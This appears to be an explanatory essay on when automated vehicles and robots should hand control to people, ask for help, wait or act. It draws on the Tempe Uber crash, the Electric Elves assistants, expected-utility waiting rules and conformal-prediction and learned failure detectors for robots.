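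It would be easy to read too much into the 78.5%. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver brakes than the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision changes at the rate

−1 + *s* · *b* / *c*²

Time-to-collision keeps falling until the braking *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. With a gap of 20 m closing at 5 m/s, that threshold is 1.25 m/s², but half as much braking, if sustained, would be just enough to avoid a collision. A driver braking at 1 m/s² is therefore handling the situation safely even though time-to-collision falls at first. Drivers also tend to intervene because a gap is closing, so a minimum soon afterwards is to be expected. Nobody knows what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

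The result does show that a handover assessment has to continue for several seconds after the driver takes control. These conditions were also fairly favourable, because many of the drivers had seen the problem for themselves. A driver who looks up from a book when an alarm sounds knows less about the situation at the start.

The drivers sometimes seem to have noticed something the car had missed. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers, and in 323 the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. Drivers can't rely on a system in that state to issue a takeover request, so they have to be watching.

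### Why supervision erodes readiness

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get less practice, yet they must handle the situations the designers did not know how to automate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

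Taking over is difficult partly because people struggle to stay attentive. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, even though they were trying to pay attention.

Trust adds to the problem. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviewed studies of air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring. All had found automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully than they should. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so every improvement short of perfection makes the remaining failures harder for a supervisor to catch.

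A person can also watch the display and still not understand the situation well. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had worked under full automation had taken in the basic facts, but they understood the situation less well and took longer to decide without the system. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss of understanding mainly to the change from working a problem out to watching a machine do it. The loss was smaller when people kept a part in the decision.

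Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If this holds for drivers, they will keep the ability to steer longer than the habit of anticipating what other traffic will do.

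### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

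| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down to where her phone is |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Label alternates between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Label changes to bicycle; predicted path is outside the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Label changes to "other"; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
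| 1.2 s | Label changes to bicycle; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as the operator steers | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The software detected an object in good time but never recognised it as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's designers also had not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered them and had trained for them.

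Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the design depended on her having already seen the danger herself. After the delay, the system was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, and by then no braking within its limit could do so.

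The operator's time budget was 0.2 s from the alert. If the alert had sounded with 1.2 s left, she would still have had less than half the average takeover time in the pooled studies. About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, the system had warned her of a disengagement, and she took control 3 seconds later, which was roughly the average time.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. This operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their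 complacency as contributing factors.

The NTSB's description of her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" is plausible but incomplete. She had put the phone there before the trip began, so she is a poor example of someone who tries to concentrate and fails. But she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had little reason from experience to expect to be needed that night.

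About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its software switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the car could not choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, varying the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, this simple automatic response would have started braking 1.4 s before impact, before the operator had looked up.

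### Do the remedies work?

Driver monitoring would most directly address what went wrong in Tempe. A camera can detect when someone looks away, and software can respond within seconds. Uber already had a camera in the car, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an infraction. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. After the crash, Uber began to monitor attention in real time and put a second person back in the car. When it returned to the road, it limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so its return doesn't show how much these changes helped.

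However, drivers can watch the road and still fail to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car failed to react to an object in its lane, and 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. Although gaze monitoring can catch a driver who is watching television, it can therefore miss one who is watching the road but trusts the car too much.

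Uber's rule that operators keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake has a similar weakness. It shortens the time they take to reach the controls, which hardly varies anyway, but does not improve their understanding of the situation.

There is a good argument for adaptive time budgets but little direct evidence. Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of them interrelated. Gaze-tracking cameras predict slow responses well but work poorly in low light or when their view is blocked, and heart-rate sensors are even noisier. A car could still use a rough estimate, for example by requesting a takeover earlier or slowing down when the driver is reading. An adaptive budget helps only if the car can detect that it is approaching its limits. In Tempe the software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 s before impact, and predicting the operator's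 response would not have lengthened that time.

Some experimental evidence supports returning the task to people from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported that people busy with other tasks missed many failures of an automated engine display. After a period of running the engine task by hand, they detected more failures once the automation resumed. Failures in this laboratory task were far more frequent than a good self-driving car would produce, so the benefit may be smaller on the road. Practice also has to include the thinking that Casner's pilots had lost, and a few minutes of steering along an empty motorway would exercise very little of it. Regular manual practice suits test operators and pilots, whose employers can schedule it, better than customers who bought the car to avoid driving.

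## Should the robot ask, wait or act?

The timing test settles the cases in which no operator could help in time. More often an answer could arrive in time but might not, and every second of waiting does some harm, such as blocking a lane or prolonging a patient's operation. The robot can act on its own judgement, ask and wait, or do something that gives the operator more time to answer. Decision theorists compare such options by expected utility. For each option, they score every possible outcome on a common scale, multiply each score by the outcome's probability and add up the results.

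### The value of asking

The simplest rule comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this. LookOut could go ahead, ask the user or do nothing, and Horvitz gave each option two scores, one for a user who wanted the service and one for a user who didn't. He used *p* and these scores to calculate each option's expected utility, and LookOut chose the option with the highest value. The scores below are invented, with 0.2 deducted for the interruption whenever LookOut asks, whatever the answer.

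| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these scores, the program should do nothing when *p* is below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and act above 80%. If an interruption lowered the score by more than about 0.44, asking would never be the best option.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action annoys people more when they are concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should then be higher. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also preferred a program to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A robot that creeps forward when its path is uncertain makes a similar compromise.

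For a robot, *p* would usually be the probability that a planned movement is right, and the robot needs a way to estimate it. Otherwise the calculation is the same. Mutlu still presents Horvitz's work as the foundational framework in university course slides on when a system should act.

For robots, the rule's weak point is its fixed score for asking, which assumes that somebody always answers and that the delay does no extra harm. Horvitz knew that people ignore questions. LookOut gave up after a while, and it waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. But his equations include neither the probability of a reply nor the harm done by waiting. This hardly matters for a calendar, because an unanswered question leaves the user no worse off than before, but a car that stops in a traffic lane to ask a question holds up everyone behind it.

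### What went wrong with the Electric Elves

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) drew on experience from their own office at the University of Southern California, where a team of software assistants called the Electric Elves served a research group. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which tracked its user's whereabouts, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and could volunteer the user to give a talk. Friday faced the same problem as a robot with a distant operator. It often could not predict whether its user would make it to a meeting, and the user knew but might not answer while other people were waiting.

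In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices which action to take and whether to ask first. If it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. When none came, colleagues who had gathered in the meeting room wasted their time. The developers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. Performance improved, but the system made some serious mistakes when it ran around the clock.

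| What Friday did | Why | What the later version did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It generalised too far from a few examples | Gave a wrong cancellation a high cost, so Friday asked first |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced a choice that it was not able to make well | Could delay the meeting to give the user more time |
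| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by 5 minutes each time | It applied a learned rule and ignored the nuisance to others | Chose one long delay over many short ones |
| Volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give | It generalised too far, then the time limit expired | Could take more time when its own judgement was poor |

Scerri and colleagues blame one-shot transfers, in which the machine commits to either asking or acting. The five-minute limit was only a small improvement, because it did not depend on how quickly people answered or how bad Friday's own decision might be. On average, users took five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they would give a talk. The developers had in effect given everybody a limit suited to someone at a desk. If an answer is equally likely to come at any moment, five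 minutes is long enough to receive 63% of the answers from the office but only 8% of those from handheld devices.

### Planning more than one transfer

The remedy was to plan several steps ahead. Scerri and colleagues define a transfer-of-control strategy as a planned sequence of actions, such as passing the decision to a person, taking it back, or changing the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually to gain time. Friday might ask its user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and then decide by itself. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

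To compare strategies, they need four quantities:

- the expected quality of each party's decision, which includes the cost of possible mistakes
- the probability that each party will answer by a given time
- the cost of leaving the decision unmade until a given time
- the price of buying time, and how much time it buys

The value of a decision at any moment is its quality minus the loss from waiting until then. The expected value of the whole strategy is the sum of these values over all moments, each weighted by the probability of an answer at that moment.

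Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every situation. Taking control back is worthwhile if, at some point, the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over the machine's. Arranging a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes. They found that a delay helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because someone who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and someone who can't be reached won't use it. They also found that no fixed number of delays is always right.

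The new version of Friday chose its actions with a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best action in every possible state while accounting for what may happen later. A single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the developers divided time so finely. The program penalized each further postponement of the same meeting more heavily and effectively ruled out a fourth. Users could also forbid particular actions, and some banned their assistant from moving meetings to lunchtime.

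Ten people used the Elves heavily over seven months in 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own. They also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions for a slot at the research meeting. A person decided the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Friday never repeated the four mistakes in the table, and its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

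This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were among the users, they judged the decisions reasonable without an independent standard, and they compared the new version with a predecessor that had failed badly. Some users also began to arrive a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting, which will have made the assistant's job easier.

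The calculated value of asking first depended on the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8 and asking before acting scored 41.9. Gaining extra time between asking and acting raised this only to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, no better than acting at once. Asking and waiting without limit scored −277 at best. That result partly reflects Scerri and colleagues' assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, which makes any long wait for a reply score very badly.

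They also generated random teams of 3 to 25 members with different abilities and reply rates. In 70% of cases, the best strategy used more than one transfer of control. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. The best strategy when waiting did a lot of harm was to give that member a brief chance to decide and then act. Longer sequences of transfers helped mainly when the harm from waiting was moderate.

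More surprisingly, as the developers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of situations in which Friday would ask rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, Friday's own mistakes mattered little, so it had less reason to ask. When the penalty was high, the risk of getting no reply was too great, so Friday acted by itself even though its judgement was poor. A machine should consult a person most when the stakes are highest if the stakes lie in making the wrong decision, but this can be the wrong policy if they lie in the delay.

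A fixed plan is adequate for a robot whose operator, task and deadlines hardly vary, such as one that works in a single warehouse. The auctions all had similar waiting costs and patterns of bidding, so the developers replaced the calculation with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then decided. In three logged auctions, the old program closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the short version with 26%, 20% and 23%.

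Scerri and colleagues also applied their model to real robots. In an earlier experiment, Michael Goodrich and colleagues had measured how a team of robots performed as its operator paid less attention to it. They compared four modes: direct teleoperation, driving by waypoints the operator set, driving by waypoints the robot picked within regions the operator chose, and full autonomy. The more autonomy the robots had, the less their performance fell when the operator neglected them. The model produced curves of the same shape, but Scerri and colleagues drew them after the experiment and chose the quality scores themselves, so they explained a known result rather than predicting a new one.

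### How long to wait

The model leads to a rule for a robot that has asked for help and not yet received an answer. Let *Qh* be the quality of the human's decision, *Qr* the quality of the robot's, and *W*(*t*) the penalty for waiting *t* seconds. The reply rate *h*(*t*) is the chance per second that an answer arrives at time *t*, given that none has arrived before then.

Suppose that the robot waits a very short time d*t* longer. With probability *h*(*t*) · d*t* an answer arrives, and the decision improves by *Qh* − *Qr*. Whether or not it arrives, the waiting cost rises by *W*′(*t*) · d*t*, where *W*′ is the rate at which the cost is growing. The robot should therefore go on waiting while

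*h*(*t*) · (*Qh* − *Qr*) > *W*′(*t*)

The same result follows from the value of a complete strategy. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t* and *S*(*T*) is the probability that none has come by time *T*, the value of waiting up to *T* and then acting is

*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) · [*Qh* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) · [*Qr* − *W*(*T*)]

Differentiating with respect to *T*, and using *h* = *f*/*S*, gives

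*V*′(*T*) = *S*(*T*) · [*h*(*T*) · (*Qh* − *Qr*) − *W*′(*T*)]

The value rises with *T* as long as the expression in square brackets is positive.

Suppose *Qh* = 10, *Qr* = 6, and answers arrive at a constant rate with a mean wait of 5 s, so *h* = 0.2 per second. If *W*(*t*) = 0.05*t*², each second of waiting adds a larger penalty than the one before. The left side of the rule is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.1*t*. They are equal at 8 s, so the robot should wait until then and then act.

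| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.0 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 7.5 |
| Ask, wait up to 8 s, then act | 8.0 |

An answer arrives within the 8 s about 80% of the time, and the result is then always better than acting at once. In the other 20%, the robot makes the decision it could have made at the start, but waiting has reduced the value of the outcome by 3.2, to 2.8. An accident investigator who looked at only one of those cases would conclude that the robot had hesitated needlessly, but given these numbers, the policy is still the best one on average.

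Any limit between 5 and 12 s yields at least 7.8, so the exact limit is not critical here. The operator's speed and whether the robot slows down matter much more. In the next table, the other numbers stay the same, and the last column assumes that the robot slows down when it asks, which halves the waiting cost to 0.025*t*².

| Mean reply time | Best limit | Value with that limit | Value without a limit | Best value after slowing down |
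|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 20 s | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 5 s | 8 s | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| 10 s | 4 s | 6.7 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 20 s | 2 s | 6.2 | −30 | 6.4 |

The robot should be willing to wait longest for the fastest operator, because a quick operator's answer is always likely to arrive soon, which makes another second of waiting worthwhile. The robot will almost never wait the full 20 s. With the slowest operator, asking gains only 0.2 over acting at once, and any real disruption from interrupting that person would cancel out the gain.

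Slowing down doubles the useful wait in each row except the first, where the limit hardly matters. For an operator who takes 5 s on average, it extends the limit from 8 to 16 s and gains 0.8, so the robot should slow down unless doing so loses more than that. The gain is smaller for the 2 s and 20 s operators, which is consistent with what Scerri and colleagues found for delaying meetings. On a motorway, however, slowing down can cause the collision that the robot is trying to avoid.

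How the waiting cost changes over time also matters. If it rises at a steady rate and the reply rate is constant, both sides of the rule stay constant, so the robot should either act at once or wait for as long as it takes. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the waiting cost stays close to zero until the last point at which the vehicle can still brake, and then jumps. The vehicle should therefore ask as early as possible and brake at that point if nobody has answered. In the earlier example of a vehicle 25 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s, the software has only about half a second before it must brake, so asking is pointless. At 100 m it would have about 5.5 s.

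A robot should not apply the rule from the first moment, because nobody answers instantly. If no answer can arrive in the first 2 s, and answers then take another 3 s on average, the reply rate starts at zero and the rule would make the robot give up almost immediately. Yet waiting up to 13 s is worth 8.3, more than in the original example. Designers therefore have to calculate *V*(*T*) over the whole range and choose the *T* that gives the highest value.

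### Silence, haste and bad advice

The constant reply rate is a convenient assumption, but probably the least realistic one in the example. It treats an operator who has been silent for ten seconds as just as likely to answer in the next second as one who has only just received the question. Scerri and colleagues considered this a reasonable approximation for people moving around an office, but a driver who hasn't responded after ten seconds may be asleep. If one operator in five is absent and the others still answer in 5 s on average, the probability that the operator is absent rises as the silence continues, and the best time limit falls from 8 s to just under 5 s.

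The robot also needs an accurate estimate of how good its own decision would be. Suppose the true value of *Qr* is 6 but the robot estimates it at 9. It then waits only 2 s, and the strategy is worth 7.2. If it underestimates *Qr* by the same amount, at 3, it waits 14 s and the strategy is worth 7.8. Overestimating does more harm in this example because the robot acts too early and misses good answers that would have arrived soon after.

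Scerri and colleagues let decision quality change over time in their general model but hold it constant in their calculations, and Friday treated every answer from its user as correct. Both assumptions are optimistic when people are in a hurry. In the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, drivers with less than 3.5 s to decide fell back on simple, cautious choices. Suppose, as an illustration, that an answer within 3.5 s is worth only 5 instead of 10. About half of all answers arrive that quickly, so the value of asking and waiting 8 s falls from 8.0 to 5.5, and the robot would do better to act at once. This suggests that the time at which an answer arrives is a poor measure of success, since the fastest answers may be the worst. A robot that postpones the deadline before it asks, so that the operator has time to think, may gain more than one that presses the operator to be quick.

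Bad advice can also come from people who have plenty of time but lack the right information. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, point out that in a disaster a human may have the best overall picture but cannot get an accurate and timely view of what each robot or software agent is facing. In earlier simulations of disaster response, following human advice sometimes made the team perform worse. They conclude that a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human advice.

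In a fuller version published in 2009, Schurr and colleagues added the option of resolving the disagreement before anyone acts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time has already passed. With the waiting penalty used above, a 3 s discussion loses about 1.1 points if it begins 2 s after the request and about 2.6 if it begins after 7 s. If the discussion is expected to improve the decision by 2 points, the robot should question the answer in the first case but not in the second. Their method can also interrupt an action partway through, so a long discussion need not use up all the available time.

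Schurr and colleagues also treated time as continuous. Methods like Friday's divide it into steps, and the machine can change its decision only between them. Coarse steps make the timing inaccurate, but shortening them slows the calculation. This hardly matters in the worked example, where a robot restricted to steps of 5 s could wait 10 s and still get almost 8.0. But 10 s would be too late for a vehicle that must brake within 9 s. Schurr and colleagues tested their method in a disaster-response simulation, which can show that the planning works but gives little evidence of how real rescuers disagree with a machine.

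All these calculations score very different outcomes on one scale, so someone has to decide, for example, how many minutes of blocked traffic are as bad as one scratched car, and how an injury compares with either. LookOut let its users set the scores themselves or, more simply, set the two probabilities at which it would ask and act. Friday's developers chose most of the weights, then tested how changing them affected its behaviour. Small changes made little difference near the chosen values but could alter its behaviour dramatically elsewhere. A robotics company that guesses its weights needs to run the same test, especially for rare and serious outcomes, for which it has the least data.

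The bans that the Elves' users imposed avoid part of this problem. A person who cannot rate how bad a lunchtime meeting is on a scale from 0 to 1 can still say never to schedule one. Combining ten such bans and requirements from different users removed 1,180 of 2,760 possible states from one version of the meeting planner and cut the time needed to compute a plan by 28%. The planner still had to weigh up the options that remained. It seems sensible to divide a robot's decisions in the same way, with its designers forbidding movements that are never acceptable and the expected-utility calculation choosing among the others.

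Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each decision in isolation. If several robots send questions to the same person, each question lowers the chance of a prompt answer to the others, so a reply rate measured with one robot will be too high for a fleet. They also suggest letting a machine make a reversible decision at once while the person keeps the right to reverse it. This would save a rover much of the time it spends waiting for a decision on which side of a rock to pass, provided that it can back out again, but it would not help a surgical robot that is about to cut a duct, because the cut cannot be reversed.

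## How can a robot tell that it needs help?

The waiting rule applies once a robot has asked for help, but something has to prompt the request while a person can still affect the outcome. Engineers use five main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What the robot checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving its design conditions | Place, speed, weather and light, against limits set by its designers | Covers only conditions that the designers listed and the robot can measure |
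| Sensor disagreement | Whether two sensors, or successive readings from one, fit together | Sensors can agree and all be wrong |
| Uncertainty | How clearly its software favours one action | The software can clearly favour a wrong action |
| Lack of progress | Whether the task is advancing | Time has already been lost |
| Predicted failure | Whether this run looks like runs that failed, or unlike runs that succeeded | Examples of failure are scarce, and unfamiliar runs can succeed |

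A map gives the longest warning, since a car restricted to certain motorways can use it to locate the end of its permitted stretch kilometres ahead. Other limits are much harder to check. Uber's software reached one of these limits in Tempe, but could not detect it without first recognising the woman as a pedestrian.

The software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, and Uber's designers could have programmed the car to slow down when successive readings disagreed in this way. Whether that would be a good rule depends on how often labels change in harmless traffic.

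Uncertainty is easy to measure badly because a robot may generate very different movements from the same image, all of them good. For example, it may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore measure whether the movements fall into a few clear groups or scatter.

A robot can keep moving without making progress. In the tests in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), some robots retried the same action in an endless loop, which a check for arm movement would miss. To give an earlier warning, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of a proposed movement before the robot makes it.

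### Why most alarms can be false

Most triggers produce a score, and the designer has to choose the threshold that sets off an alarm. A low threshold interrupts runs that would have succeeded, and a high one misses failures. Römer and colleagues tested this trade-off on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. Their system, FIPER, combines two signals: unfamiliar camera images and scattered movements.

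| Alarm when | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals exceed a strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals exceed a sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal exceeds a sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last version catches every failure because it stops almost every run. Designers can also require the score to stay high for a while before the alarm sounds. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), it must be above the threshold for three frames, so one noisy frame does not stop the robot.

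Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and its detector catches 90% of failures and interrupts 5% of good runs. In 10,000 runs there are 100 failures, which produce 90 alarms, and 9,900 good runs, which produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are true. In general,

share of alarms that are true = *p* · *c* / [*p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f*]

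where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *c* the share of failures caught and *f* the share of good runs interrupted. If the robot failed in 20% of its runs, the same detector would be right 82% of the time. Improving the robot therefore makes its alarms less believable unless the detector improves too. With a failure rate of 1%, the detector could interrupt only about 0.9% of good runs if half of its alarms were to be true.

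Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, apply this formula to their detector. From guaranteed values of *c* and *f*, they calculate that at least 58 to 71% of its alarms are true, depending on the settings. This percentage is useful to an operator, but it would be lower for a robot that failed less often than theirs.

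### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Choosing a threshold by feel gives no assurance about how often the robot will make errors. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies a more principled method to robots that plan with a large language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model in the paper's system, KnowNo, writes four possible next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

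Language models can be confident and wrong, so these numbers are not reliable probabilities. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases:

1. Collect *N* cases for which a person has marked the right option.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option, so that a high score means a bad mistake.
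3. Choose a permitted error ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new case, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.
5. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask.

With 99 cases and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is set by the score at position 100 × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. If that score is 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and a third option 0.15, two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the confidences were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl would be above it, and the robot would act without asking.

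The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. There is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the right option passes the threshold. The proof doesn't require the language model to be good. A worse model produces higher scores, which lower the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with the weaker GPT-3.5, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

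The guarantee is only that the right option will be among those kept in at least 90% of cases, on average. To extend the guarantee to completing tasks, Ren and colleagues have to assume that the person answers correctly, the language model has an accurate description of the scene and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In their kitchen tests, the plan was right in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, compared with 51% without any help.

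The average is also taken over the different sets of 99 cases that the designers could have collected, so the success rate for any one set may fall below the target. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they based each sequence's score on the lowest confidence that any correct step received, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

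The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, so the robot can be right less often than that when it decides alone. If it asks for help in 60 cases out of 100, and all ten permitted errors fall among the other 40, it will be wrong in a quarter of its unaided decisions and the guarantee will still hold.

A robot may also have to ask many questions to reach its target success rate. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at least once in 92% of them. Ren and colleagues had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so everyday tasks may require fewer questions.

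### When conditions change

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases don't resemble the old ones, because the new score is then not equally likely to fall at every place in the ranking. If half the cases in a different kitchen scored above 0.8, the right option would be missing half the time, and no one could tell from the calculation.

Calibration can also fail by making a detector raise too many alarms. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calibrated failure detectors for robots that fold towels and wipe up spills. When they crumpled the towel at the start, or used a green one where the training data had only white and grey, most detectors did worse with their old thresholds, and some flagged almost every run. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, since even the successful runs were often slow and jerky. Recalibrating on successful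 runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot meeting those conditions for the first time has no such runs to use.

Podolinsky and colleagues offer a partial remedy by calibrating for missed failures and false alarms together. Their method sets no threshold if the data cannot support both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions of their experiment, depending on the target. Where it did set a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks in 40 to 86% of repetitions, compared with at most 21% for the older methods.

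A robot also needs to judge whether an answer would help. If it cannot grip either bowl, telling it which one to pick up is no use. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to distinguish an ambiguous instruction, which the robot should ask about, from a task it cannot do, which requires more training.

### Detecting failure in learned movements

KnowNo needs a list of options, which many newer robots never produce. These robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. So a separate monitor has to judge from the robot's behavior, or from the network's internal activity, whether the task is going wrong.

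*SAFE* (2025) found that when a vision-language-action model (VLA) was failing, its internal activity tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. The paper's failure detector is a small network trained on successful and failed runs to recognise that region. In simulation, the version that did better on new tasks ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on tasks absent from its training. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

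Xu and colleagues trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs, because nobody can collect examples of every way a robot might fail. It scores how unusual the robot's observations are and compares the score with a threshold that changes during the task. On average, the best version for each task reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so random guessing gives 50%.

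These figures don't show whether the alarm came early enough. In two failed real-robot runs that *SAFE* illustrates, it came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore marked the moment of failure in each failed run and counted only alarms raised by then. They also trained their detector on the part of each run before the failure, reasoning that later images teach it what a dropped bowl looks like rather than what happens before the drop.

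The new detector caught 48% of real-robot failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A version of *SAFE* caught 45% and 25%. The gain was larger in simulation, where the new detector caught 39% of failures on kinds of movement that were not in its training data, against 30%.

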